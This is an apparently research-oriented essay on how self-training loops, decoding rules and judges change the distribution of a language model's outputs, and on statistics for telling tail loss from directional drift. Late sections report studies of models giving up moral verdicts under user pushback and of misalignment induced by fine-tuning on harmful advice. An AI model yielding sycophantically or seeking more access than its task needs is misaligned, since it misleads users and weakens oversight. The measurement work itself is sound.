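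With 8 real pictures per round, 42% of 192 runs failed, compared with 9% of 576 runs with 72 real pictures. Some runs failed and others didn't under the same set-up, so a single run with 8 real pictures would have been little guide to the risk of failure.

Running hundreds of full sequences for every possible setting is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues forecast the risk from single rounds:

1. They trained many models for one round each, on sets with different numbers of rare examples.
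2. They recorded how the models' outputs depended on those numbers.
3. They used exact counting probabilities to calculate how the numbers would change over six rounds.

They also tested the method on ten kinds of generator that produced points in a plane. For nine of them, the forecast failure rate differed from the observed one by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. Its outputs became stranger from round to round, so later rounds were hard to predict from a single one. Shortening its sampling procedure reduced the error to 4.9 points.

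In the clothing experiment, if each generator had only reproduced the proportions in its training set, 22% of runs with 8 real pictures should have failed, but 42% did. With 72 real pictures, the expected rate was 4% and the observed rate was 9%. Forecasts based on single rounds were closer, at 35% and 11%. Random sampling explains some of the losses, but these networks lost typical bags more often than copying alone would.

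A broad category can hide such a loss. When the researchers added noise to the recycled pictures, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed some T-shirts across the classifier's boundary into the bag category while scattering the typical bags. In a language model, the measured rate of a behaviour could stay the same while its clearest examples disappeared.

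### Outputs that come back

In the basic Wright-Fisher model, a variant that disappears never returns. A neural network, however, can produce outputs that were absent from its training sample, because it generalises from the sample and may retain much from earlier training. Riis proves the exact match with the genetic model only for word-counting models that give unseen words a probability of zero, and doesn't claim that the match holds for modern networks.

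Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how many of a text's rarer words, those outside its 1,000 most frequent, survived repeated training. He first used trigram models, which choose each word from counts of short word sequences. After 12 generations of training on their own output, the models kept 20% of the rarer words in a book by Darwin and 18% in one by Melville. Random sampling of word frequencies predicted both figures with no adjustable parameter.

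The prediction failed for OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, which kept 59% of the rarer words after ten generations instead of the predicted 33%. Le thinks the extra words probably came from the pretrained weights, since every generation restarted from them. But a small network trained from scratch to spell kept only 4% after six generations, because it misspelled most rare words as soon as it began to copy. So neural networks can restore rare material or lose it faster than sampling alone would.

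To see how restoration works, suppose that in the 30-sample example, 90% of each new model's outputs follow its training sample and 10% follow its original pretrained weights, which show the behaviour 1% of the time. In 74% of runs, the behaviour's share now falls to 0.1% instead of zero. The behaviour then has about a 3% chance of appearing in the next sample of 30, so it can return even after many generations. The expected share is still 1%, and most runs still show an initial fall.

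Geneticists describe a similar balance between sampling, which removes variants, and mutation, which creates them. Adapting the formula of Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues to *N* single copies, each of which turns into a new variant with small probability μ, the chance that two random copies differ settles near

2μ*N*/(1 + 2μ*N*).

With a mutation probability of 1%, this is 0.38 for 30 copies and 0.98 for 3,000. Even a low rate of regeneration can therefore offset the losses from sampling when the training set is large.

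Regeneration can also move the expected average. If the pretrained weights in the last example showed the behaviour 5% of the time, the expected share would rise from 1% to 1.4% in one round and approach 5% over many rounds. The average over runs would rise steadily, even though no step in the loop selected outputs by score.

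## Which steps of self-training remove rare outputs, and which push behaviour one way?

Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, can remove rare outputs regardless of their scores. Judges and filters push behaviour one way when their selections correlate with the score. Training doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a model that learns from new examples also keeps some of its earlier tendencies.

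All three kinds of step fit into an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let *z* be an output's score and *w* its weight, the number of copies that reach the next model's training set. Then

change in mean = Cov(*w*, *z*)/E[*w*] + E[*w*Δ*z*]/E[*w*].

The first term is the selection differential from the breeder's equation, which here is the mean score of the kept outputs minus the mean score of all candidates. The second term covers training, and its Δ*z* is the gap between a training output's score and the mean score of what the next model writes in its place.

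A rule that ignores scores can also produce a selection differential. The earlier formula for squared probabilities is the first term of Price's equation, with each text's probability as its weight. A gap between the kept outputs and the candidates is therefore not enough to establish directional pressure. An analyst also has to know what determines the weights.

### Decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers can choose among several rules for picking one:

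- A temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours common tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-*p*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and drops the rest.
- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Beam search extends several partial texts at once, looking for the most probable whole text.

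Temperature and nucleus sampling can remove insults from a model's outputs without using a toxicity score. If a model opens 96% of its answers to some prompt with a polite word and 4% with an insult, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 reduces the insult's share to 1.8%. If the next model reproduces that share and decodes at the same temperature, the share falls to 0.7%, and a round later to 0.2%. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 removes the insult in the first round, because the polite word's probability alone exceeds 95%.

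Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 can exclude up to 5% of the probability at every token. If it excluded exactly 5% each time, only 0.6% (0.95<sup>100</sup>) of the 100-token texts that the model would otherwise write would contain no excluded tokens. So the rule alters nearly all texts, often by a word or two, rather than removing only the rarest 5%. The score changes only if it depends on those words.

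### Sampling or picking the likeliest

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, gave an early explanation of why the decoding rule matters in a self-training loop. They imagined photographs of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse". If the classifier always gives the most likely label, it labels every new worker a nurse, and those labels enter the next training set. If it instead samples its labels, it labels two-thirds of the new workers nurses, and the proportion stays the same.

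They turned this into a bound. Suppose a model's average score differs from that of its training data by at most δ in expectation, and this error doesn't grow as the data accumulate. If each round adds *m* human-labelled and *k* model-labelled examples, the expected gap between the model and the original human data never exceeds

δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

The limit is 2δ when the model produces half of the new labels and 5δ when it produces 80%. This bound applies to expected values, so an individual run can still vary randomly because its samples are finite.

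A large initial error makes the bound useless, as an experiment with photographs of everyday activities showed. In activities where women made up about 70% of the labelled people, the first model labelled 90% as women. When models supplied 80% of the new labels, that share reached 97% after 16 rounds. In activities where most of the people were men, the share labelled as men grew. The predictions shifted towards the majority in each group of activities, whereas a preference for one gender would have shifted both groups the same way. An average over all the photographs could have hidden both changes.

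Taori and Hashimoto also ran the loop on text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on RealToxicityPrompts for 13 rounds, restarting from the original weights each time and keeping all earlier data. Models generated 80% of the new continuations.

| Decoding rule | Toxic outputs, start to end | Quotation marks per output, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 14.5% to 14.5% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
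| Beam search, 10 beams | 14.5% to 11.5% | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Beam search reduced toxicity but more than doubled the number of quotation marks, which the researchers counted because repetitive outputs were full of them. It improved one metric and worsened the other without using either to choose outputs. Nucleus sampling left toxicity unchanged even though it drops improbable tokens, perhaps because adding fresh human text and restarting from the original weights offset the loss of those tokens.

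The human text also affects the direction of drift. Kovač, Perez and colleagues found in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) that the properties of this text affected whether a loop amplified or reduced an initial political bias.

### Early stopping in diffusion models

The error that *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* isolates goes by the name of truncation, but it doesn't cut off a tail. The last steps of removing noise are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, at a time *t*<sub>0</sub> before the end. Even if everything else is perfect, an output *x* then becomes

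e<sup>−*t*<sub>0</sub>/2</sup>*x* + √(1 − e<sup>−*t*<sub>0</sub></sup>) × noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each generation shrinks the data slightly towards zero and blurs them. Without fresh data, repetition would turn any starting distribution into that same normal distribution.

If a share α of each training set is fresh real data, the process stops part of the way there. The final distribution keeps a fraction

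αe<sup>−*nt*<sub>0</sub>/2</sup>/(1 − (1 − α)e<sup>−*nt*<sub>0</sub>/2</sup>)

of each feature of order *n*. The mean has order 1, skewness involves order 3, and finer irregularities have higher orders. With 10% fresh data and *t*<sub>0</sub> = 0.01, the model keeps 95% of the mean, 87% of the third-order feature and 66% of a tenth-order one (calculated here). More fresh data reduces the loss, but only shortening *t*<sub>0</sub> towards zero from round to round removes it in theory.

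This process ignores scores and moves the mean towards zero on whatever scale the developers chose for the data. The spread doesn't always shrink. Data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 become wider, so the result is weak evidence for the general claim that self-training removes tails. When the researchers retrained image models for eight generations, the pictures lost fine detail, but the researchers attribute this to errors in the trained networks, because early stopping adds fine-grained noise. The theory also doesn't apply to language models that write token by token, because they have no such stopping step.

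### Judges and filters

A judge applies directional pressure when its choices correlate with the metric. If six answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their mean is 0.4. A judge that keeps the two highest produces a training set with a mean of 0.7, so the selection differential is 0.3. Picking two at random would give a differential of zero on average.

A small experiment from 2026 followed this process through repeated training. It was a five-week course project reported in a forum post, so its results need more caution than those of a reviewed paper. The experimenter first fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept two of the six, and the model trained on those. The experimenter then used separate prompts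 to measure the trait on a scale from 0 to 1.

Spread was the standard deviation of the six answers' scores, and agreement was the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Over 367 rounds, spread multiplied by agreement accounted for 80% of the variance in the selection differential (R² = 0.80).

Much of that fit follows from arithmetic, because the selection differential comes from a covariance, which is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores, the top two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the product needs almost no correction (calculated here).

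The result for training, the second term in Price's equation, is more informative. Over 340 rounds, the mean of the kept answers missed the next measured score by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The improvement is modest for a single round but accumulates over a run. Forecasts of a run's final score from first-round measurements missed by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

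Runs moved mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect if selection uses up the spread. In a single trial, adding the original model's answers to a pool that had lost its variety restored the spread, and the judge could move the trait again. Mixing in older outputs, the usual remedy for tail loss, can therefore give a judge new differences to select from. In another single trial, a judge that always favoured the least risky answer reversed a run that had climbed near the top of the scale.

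In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, agreement changed enough during training to move some runs up and others down. Opposite movements in repeated runs therefore don't rule out selection by a judge.

A judge can also favour a trait that nobody asked it to rate. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, repeatedly trained a version of Llama 2 on its own answers, which another model ranked for helpfulness. The answers became longer as they became more helpful. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A stronger instruction made the answers much less helpful.

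One way to isolate a judge's effect is to compare its selection with a random selection of the same size. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, using Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. One filter kept a random 70% of the 50,000 passages in each generation. Another kept the 70% that a larger model rated best on question answering, consistency and summarisation. They then measured how reliably sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structure.

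In Llama 2, this correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.31 over ten generations without a filter and to 0.33 with the random filter. With the quality filter, it ended at 0.48. The effect therefore came from discarding text by quality rating rather than from discarding 30% of it, even though the ratings didn't measure grammatical structure directly.

### The pull of the prior

A model's existing biases can also shift its average. Cognitive scientists study this through iterated learning, a theory of how language passes from one learner to the next. In its Bayesian form, each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. The learner updates those probabilities using the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next.

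Suppose a model can write in a blunt style, in which 70% of answers are harsh, or a tactful style, in which 30% are. The first model is blunt. Each later learner starts with an 80% prior for the tactful style and sees one answer from its predecessor. Even if that answer is harsh, the tactful style has a 63% probability. A learner that adopts the likelier style will therefore always be tactful, so the share of harsh answers drops from 70% to 30% in one generation. If each learner instead picks a style at random according to its updated probabilities, 80% of learners are tactful in the long run, and harsh answers average 38%.

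Harsh answers were the majority at the start, so their decline isn't tail loss. Nothing rewarded mildness either, and if the prior had favoured the blunt style, a first model that was tactful would have become harsher. The pull toward the prior isn't score-blind, because two equally probable outputs can support hypotheses with different priors. But it isn't directional pressure, because the score plays no part in it.

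According to Guo and colleagues, Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of learners who sample a hypothesis in proportion to its probability converges to the prior. Ren and colleagues argue that learners who adopt the likeliest hypothesis narrow their beliefs to one that the prior favours. This narrowing requires a prior strong enough to withstand the examples. If the prior in the case above were 60%, one harsh answer would outweigh it, and the chain would keep switching between the two styles.

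Ren and colleagues found a similar contest in language models. They asked a model to infer which objects turn on a light, had it write new examples from its rule, and gave those to a fresh copy. The examples did not settle whether one object, a "screen", turned on the light, but the prompt could include an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the copies became surer that the screen did not turn on the light. This belief grew more easily when the examples carried less evidence, and under those conditions it approached certainty for five of six prompts. The models learned only from text in their prompts, so the experiment supports the theory but does not show that training a model's weights has the same effect.

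Repeated runs from one starting point may all move the same way under either a pull towards a prior or a steady reward. Different starting points are more informative, since a prior should lower a high start and raise a low one. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary text with artificially regular text, and their measure of grammatical structure fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for the first and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the second. The gap nearly closed, as convergence to a prior would predict, but because both values fell, a general decline towards a floor could also explain the result. A start below 0.31 would have distinguished the two explanations better.

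### Is what disappears simply what is rare?

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) disputes that frequency predicts which features of language survive self-training, as it would if self-training only removed rare material. The paper follows 17 features of English through 11 generations of five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each feature has a structural depth, the number of nested grammatical dependencies it needs, which ranges from 0 for em dashes to 3 for subjunctives.

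In GPT-2, linking words such as "however" more than doubled, hedges rose by 44% and em dashes by 29%. Questions fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Frequency alone doesn't explain this pattern. Coordination (joining words or clauses with "and" or "or") fell by 14%, although it was far more common than linking words in ordinary sampling from GPT-2, at 32 occurrences per 1,000 tokens compared with 1.6. Across all five models, the rate of change had a rank correlation of 0.54 with depth and 0.23 with frequency.

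The control was GPT-2 fine-tuned on 3,000 fresh human texts per generation. In this control, depth had almost no correlation with change (0.04). The control is better evidence that self-training caused the losses than that it caused the gains. No feature in the control fell faster than 0.022 per generation, about 20% over the whole run, so the large losses seem to come from self-training. But the fastest-growing feature rose by 0.046 per generation, or roughly half over ten generations, which is comparable to the rise in hedges under self-training.

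The evidence for depth is also weaker than the pooled correlation suggests. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant, and three repeat runs of six generations gave only 0.09 to 0.18. The preprint also contains careless errors. It counts 12 features with reliable changes in one passage and 10 in another, and it misattributes *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, a paper by Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025). That paper describes another uneven loss, in which models lose factual accuracy before fluency.

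The decoding rule explains part of the pattern. Surface markers such as linking words rose in the main runs, which used a temperature of 0.9, kept only the 50 most likely tokens and penalised repetition. With plain sampling for five generations, these markers fell by about 11%, while features of depth 2 fell by 26.5%. With tighter nucleus sampling, nearly everything fell. Deep features therefore declined faster than surface markers even without truncation, but the rise in surface markers depended on the settings.

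A decoding rule's immediate effect can also differ from what happens in the self-training loop. Greedy decoding cut GPT-2's linking words from 1.60 to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and raised its passives from 5.6 to 13.2. In the loop, which favoured likely tokens less strictly, linking words rose and passives fell.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that frequency matters. They tracked 50 grammatical constructions and found that, after ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. More frequent constructions also survived longer, with a correlation of 0.73 between frequency and survival time. Their evidence deserves more weight than the other study's evidence against an effect of frequency, because their models were larger and they ran each condition with five random seeds.

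The two findings are partly compatible. The constructions that Guo and colleagues saw disappear first, such as rhetorical questions, were rare but also depended on context, and purely grammatical ones disappeared later. Both studies also found that irregular verb forms declined. Rarity raises the risk of loss, but it doesn't determine which features disappear, and some uncommon features spread.

### Many texts, one behaviour

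The question is difficult partly because "rare" can describe either a text or a behaviour. In the earlier example, insulting was a rare behaviour, but the stock insult was the most probable single text. Conversely, a common behaviour can consist entirely of texts that are each improbable.

A hypothetical model complies with 70% of borderline requests. Its compliant answers all begin with "Sure" and continue in one of 700 equally probable ways. It refuses the other 30% with a single sentence that begins with "Sorry". Each compliant answer therefore has a probability of 0.1%, compared with 30% for the refusal.

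Greedy decoding makes the model always comply, because "Sure" is the likelier first word. If we instead search for the most probable whole text, we get the stock refusal every time. Among gentler rules, a temperature of 0.5 applied token by token raises compliance from 70% to 84%, while squaring the probabilities of whole texts raises refusals from 30% to 99%. All of these rules are score-blind and favour likely outputs, yet they move the refusal rate in opposite directions. To forecast the direction, we therefore need to specify whether the rule acts on tokens or on whole texts.

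Researchers may miss contraction if they measure only the diversity of vocabulary and phrasing. The hypotheses in the analysis by Ren and colleagues are general tendencies, such as a preference for concise answers, and many different texts can express each one. A model can therefore settle on one tendency and lose a whole kind of behaviour while still writing varied text.

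## What can two sets of scores show?

Scores from an earlier and a later model can show which part of the distribution changed and can sometimes rule out lost outputs as the whole explanation, but they can't show why outputs disappeared. Most of these comparisons need the individual scores, because many different changes can lower the average by the same amount.

### The shift function

The shift function compares two distributions quantile by quantile. An analyst subtracts the earlier model's 10th percentile from the later model's 10th percentile, does the same at every other level, and plots the differences from lowest to highest. If *F*(*x*) is the share of earlier scores at or below *x*, and *G* is the same function for the later scores, the difference at score *x* is

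Δ(*x*) = *G*<sup>−1</sup>(*F*(*x*)) − *x*.

Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, proved that this is essentially the only function of the score that turns the earlier distribution into the later one when added to the score. The function describes distributions rather than individual outputs, so a drop of 1.78 at the 99th percentile doesn't mean that any answer became 1.78 points milder. The answers that used to be there may have disappeared.

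The table applies the function to the exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each change lowers the mean by 0.158.

| Change | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of outputs lost | −0.006 | −0.049 | −0.37 | −1.78 |
| Every score cut by 15.8% | −0.017 | −0.109 | −0.36 | −0.73 |
| Every score lowered by 0.158 | −0.158 | −0.158 | −0.158 | −0.158 |

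Lowering every score by the same amount gives a horizontal line, and cutting every score by the same percentage gives a straight sloping line. Losing the top 5% gives a curve, −ln(0.95 + 0.05e<sup>*x*</sup>), which stays close to zero for most scores and then bends sharply down. At the 90th percentile, the lost tail and the percentage cut give almost the same value, so readers couldn't tell them apart if an evaluator published only the mean and the 90th percentile.

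Epidemiologists have used nearly the same plot to ask whether a risk factor makes all children heavier or only the heaviest ones. In *Risk factors for childhood obesity*, a horizontal line away from zero would mean that the whole distribution of body-mass index had shifted, and a line rising from zero would mean that only the upper quantiles differed.

Random sampling makes any shift function estimated from data uneven, so Doksum and Sievers, in *Plotting with confidence*, put a confidence band around the entire curve. If no horizontal line fits inside the band, the analyst can reject a uniform shift. If no straight line fits, the analyst can also reject every combination of shifting and rescaling.

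These bands are least informative in the tails. The simplest one has no upper limit near the top of the distribution, so it can't show that a high quantile fell. With equal samples, a 95% band requires about 1,500 outputs from each model to have an upper limit at the 95th percentile, and about 37,000 to have one at the 99th (calculated here from their formula). Doksum and Sievers prefer a band that accounts for the greater precision of cumulative shares near 0 and 1. It is much narrower in the tails and a little wider in the centre. When they drew 100 observations from each of two bell curves that differed in both mean and spread, only this band correctly ruled out a uniform shift.

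### Tests that detect a difference but not its kind

*Beyond differences in means* (Rousselet, Pernet and Wilcox) presents the shift function to neuroscientists as one of several robust ways to compare two groups. Rousselet (2020) uses worked examples to show what more familiar tests leave out. A *t* test compares two means, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

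Rousselet simulated 300 observations per group. In one example, the groups were bell curves with different centres, and both a *t*-test and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found a clear difference (*t* = −7.56). In another, he stretched the upper half of one skewed group by up to 30%, and both tests did so again (*t* = −3.74, *p* = 0.0002; Kolmogorov-Smirnov *p* = 0.012). Only the shift functions, which compare the groups decile by decile, distinguished the two examples. Every decile of the bell curves differed by around 0.6. In the skewed groups, the lower five deciles hardly differed, and the gap then widened steadily up to the ninth. The confidence intervals widened too, so the estimates were least precise in the upper deciles, where the difference was largest.

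The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also detects lost tails poorly. Deleting the top 5% of outputs creates a gap of only 0.05 between the cumulative distributions, however extreme the lost scores were. With 300 outputs from each model, significance at the 5% level requires a gap of 0.111, so the test would usually miss this loss.

### Splitting the change in the mean

A mean can also be broken down exactly into contributions from the bulk and the tail. The analyst picks a threshold on the earlier model's scores, such as its 95th percentile, and applies the same threshold to the later model. As before, *p* is the tail's share of outputs, and *T* and *B* are the mean scores of the tail and the bulk. Writing Δ for the change between models and a bar for the average of the two models' values,

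change in mean = (1 − *p̄*)Δ*B* + *p̄*Δ*T* + (*T̄* − *B̄*)Δ*p*.

The three terms measure the change in the bulk, the change in tail severity and the change in tail frequency.

Suppose the bulk averages 10 and the tail averages 80 in both models, and the tail's share falls from 5% to 1%. The mean falls from 13.5 to 10.7. The bulk and severity terms are zero, so the frequency term, 70 × (−0.04) = −2.8 points, accounts for the whole fall.

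A similar fall in the mean can have a different make-up. Suppose the bulk average drops from 10 to 9, the tail average from 80 to 70 and the tail's share from 5% to 3%. The mean then falls by 2.67, of which 0.96 comes from the lower bulk average, 0.40 from the lower tail average (severity) and 1.31 from the smaller tail share (frequency). Rarer extreme outputs therefore account for only about half of the fall.

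Averaging the two models' values is a convention. Using only the earlier model's values gives slightly different contributions and leaves a remainder of 0.18 in this example. If the later model has no tail outputs, *T* has no value for that model, and the natural choice is to set the severity term to zero.

Applied to the three changes in the exponential distribution, with the threshold at the earlier 95th percentile, the split gives these contributions:

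| Change | Bulk | Tail severity | Tail frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of outputs lost | 0 | 0 | −0.158 |
| Every score cut by 15.8% | −0.085 | −0.006 | −0.067 |
| Every score lowered by 0.158 | −0.134 | 0 | −0.024 |

Cutting every score by the same percentage produces a substantial frequency term because some outputs fall below the threshold. A drop in tail frequency is therefore weak evidence of lost outputs unless the bulk of the distribution is unchanged.

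The threshold must stay at the earlier model's 95th percentile. If an analyst recalculated it for the later model, 5% of outputs would lie above it by definition, and the frequency term would always be zero. When the top 5% of the exponential distribution disappears, an analyst who makes this mistake would attribute 0.089 of the fall to the bulk and 0.069 to severity, so a pure loss of extreme outputs would look like a general softening.

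### How far can lost outputs move a mean?

The largest possible effect of losing outputs depends on only two quantities: the share lost, ε, and the standard deviation of the earlier scores, σ. Let *K* be 1 for an output that survives and 0 for one that doesn't, so that its average is 1 − ε. If the survivors keep their relative frequencies, the selection term of Price's equation, with *K* as the weight and *X* as the score, gives

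change in mean = Cov(*K*, *X*)/(1 − ε).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *K* is √(ε(1 − ε)), so

|change in mean| ≤ σ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, losing 5% of outputs can move the average by at most 3.4 points, whichever outputs are lost. That loss therefore can't fully explain a 10-point move, which would require losing at least 31% of outputs.

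The change in the mean reaches the limit when all the lost outputs share one score and all the survivors share another. This happens in the example with 958 answers at 0.03 and 42 at 0.70, where the mean falls by 0.028. For the exponential distribution, losing the top 5% lowers the mean by 0.158, while the limit is 0.229.

The same limit holds if outputs become rarer without vanishing. *K* is then each output's chance of survival, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with a given mean varies most when it takes only the values 0 and 1. The limit does not apply if the model replaces the lost outputs with a new kind of output, because the new outputs' scores could lie anywhere on the scale.

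This check can also fail because of bad inputs. A few extreme scores may account for most of the standard deviation. If a small sample misses them, the limit will be too low, and the analyst might wrongly rule out tail loss. The figure used for the share lost may also be wrong, because nobody observes that share directly.

### Ranking the later outputs among the earlier ones

The relative distribution gives a minimum for that share. Mark Handcock, Martina Morris and others brought the method into the social sciences in the 1990s, and *Relative distribution analysis in Stata* (Jann, 2021) explains it. The method ranks each later score by the fraction of earlier scores at or below it. If the two distributions are identical, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density of the ranks at any point, called the relative density, is the ratio of the later density to the earlier one at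 the corresponding score.

Removing the top 5% of outputs makes the relative density 1/0.95, or 1.053, up to rank 0.95 and zero above it. Losing a share ε of outputs can't raise the relative density above 1/(1 − ε) anywhere, so a peak of 2 would mean that at least half of the earlier outputs had gone, if loss were the only cause. A uniform fall of 0.158 in the exponential example fails this check because it puts 14.6% of outputs below zero, where the earlier model had none, and removing outputs can't create new scores. An estimated peak is noisy, though, and one sparse bin in a histogram can inflate it.

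Researchers often also divide the relative density into location and shape. Handcock and Janssen, in *Statistical Inference for the Relative Density*, did this for the earnings of working women and men. The method moves one distribution until its centre matches the other's, and treats any remaining difference as shape. Jann allows either the mean or the median as the centre. The median is safer for a skewed metric, but a one-sided loss also moves it a little.

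That small adjustment can mislead. Jann describes a polarisation index that compares the spread of two distributions around their medians, separately for the lower and upper halves. Negative values mean the later distribution is more concentrated. After the exponential distribution loses its top 5%, subtracting 0.049 from the earlier scores aligns the medians. The index is then −0.095 in both halves (calculated here), so the low scores appear to have contracted as much as the high ones, although only high scores were lost. This happens because the subtraction moves the lowest earlier scores below zero, where there are no later scores, so the later distribution appears to have lost its lower tail.

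For quantities that are always positive, such as wages, Jann suggests multiplying instead of subtracting. The index is then −0.008 in the lower half and −0.057 in the upper half, which places the contraction mostly in the upper half, roughly where it happened. The unadjusted relative density shows the loss more clearly than either version.

### When "location" means the mean

Another popular method builds the mean into its definition of location. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average squared difference between their matching quantiles, or the average square of the shift function. *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (2011) uses this distance to define means and variances for data in which each entry is a whole distribution, such as one patient's pulse readings. As *Multiple factor analysis of distributional data* (2018) explains, it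 splits exactly into three parts:

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ).

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between matching quantiles. The parts represent location, size and shape.

| Change to the exponential distribution | Location | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of outputs lost | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.042 |
| Every score lowered by 0.158 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

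The location part is the same in both rows because it is only the squared change in the mean. An analyst who read it as a shift in typical outputs would mistake tail loss for such a shift. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026), which applies the split to the evaluation of models, labels this part "bias". In a discussion of language models, that label could lead readers to infer that something pushed the scores. Squaring also removes the sign, so the split can't show whether scores went up or down.

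The other two parts, size and shape, are both zero for a uniform shift, so a large value for either is good evidence that the shift wasn't uniform. Unlike the shift function, they don't show which end of the distribution changed.

### Comparing the same questions

Evaluators usually put the same questions to both models, so they can compare answers question by question. A stable average may then turn out to hide large changes. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, of models from 30 open lineages. They measured how readily each checkpoint gave up a moral judgement when the user disagreed. A trial went as follows:

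1. The user described an action and asked whether it was wrong or acceptable.
2. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and ran every question with both verdicts.
3. The user disagreed, challenged the answer or made a neutral remark.
4. The model gave a second verdict.

The neutral remark matters because models often change their answers without any pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Huang and Cai therefore counted only the extra reversals under pressure. They averaged these over 240 questions to get the amount of yielding, and they call the set of values for the individual questions an item map.

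The amount typically changed by 0.11 in probability between the base model and the released one, rising in some lineages and falling in others. The item maps changed much more. In one question, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Disagreement raised Hermes-3's probability of reversing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's model, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, that probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

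Huang and Cai then tested how well one model's map predicted another's, after allowing for how each question behaved without pressure. For the released Tülu-3 8B, the map from its own checkpoint at the preceding training stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while the map from a model trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. They also predicted which fifth of the questions Tülu-3 70B would yield on most. Predictions from its own earlier checkpoint were 90% correct, compared with 50% for predictions from a model trained by the other route.

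These results are good evidence that similar averages can hide different weaknesses. They don't distinguish tail loss from directional pressure, because the training data, the objective and the length of training all changed between checkpoints. An item map also records only one average effect per question, so it can't show whether a few extreme answers to that question have disappeared.

Tracking only the questions that drew the worst answers can make an unchanged model appear to improve. If a model has a 4.2% chance of giving a toxic answer to each of 1,000 questions, a first run will produce about 42 toxic answers. When the same model answers those 42 questions again, only about two of the new answers will be toxic, and an analyst who followed just those questions would report a fall of 96%. To avoid this, the analyst can use one sample from the earlier model to choose the questions and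 a second, independent sample from that model as the baseline for measuring change.

### What an aligned rate can show

Kaplan also pairs answers by question. The drift instrument includes 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access than its task needs, and asks each one in six wordings. Another language model labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of replies labelled aligned. Kaplan resamples whole questions when calculating uncertainty, because the six wordings of a question aren't independent evidence.

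The labels are yes or no, so the aligned rate determines their entire distribution and a shift function would add nothing. Nobody could split a fall in the rate into changes in frequency and severity. The instrument is designed to detect a change reliably, but its readings don't show whether rare replies disappeared or common ones got worse.

Kaplan also had a second judge grade the replies from 1 to 7, so we can roughly estimate the split. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on risky rather than prudent financial advice lowered its aligned rate by 41.2 percentage points and its mean grade by 3.19. The mean grades of aligned and misaligned replies can differ by at most 6 points, so the change in the aligned rate can account for at most 2.47 of the fall (0.412 × 6). At least 0.72 must have come from lower grades among replies with the same label (calculated here). For Qwen3.5-9B, trained only on harmful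 medical advice and tested without step-by-step reasoning, the aligned rate fell by 42.9 points. That could account for a fall of up to 2.57 in the mean grade, which is more than the actual fall of 2.28. The grades cover only one of the two samples behind each aligned rate, so neither calculation is exact.

A grading scale can't show much difference between models when most replies already get the top score. With reasoning on, 97% of the replies from the model trained on correct advice scored 7. A version trained on 75% harmful advice was aligned only 1.2 percentage points less often, and its mean grade was 0.02 lower. With reasoning off, the same weights were aligned 30.4 percentage points less often. Kaplan thinks the ceiling explains only part of that contrast. Either way, the small difference with reasoning on is weak evidence of how the model behaves with it off.

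### How many outputs does a tail need?

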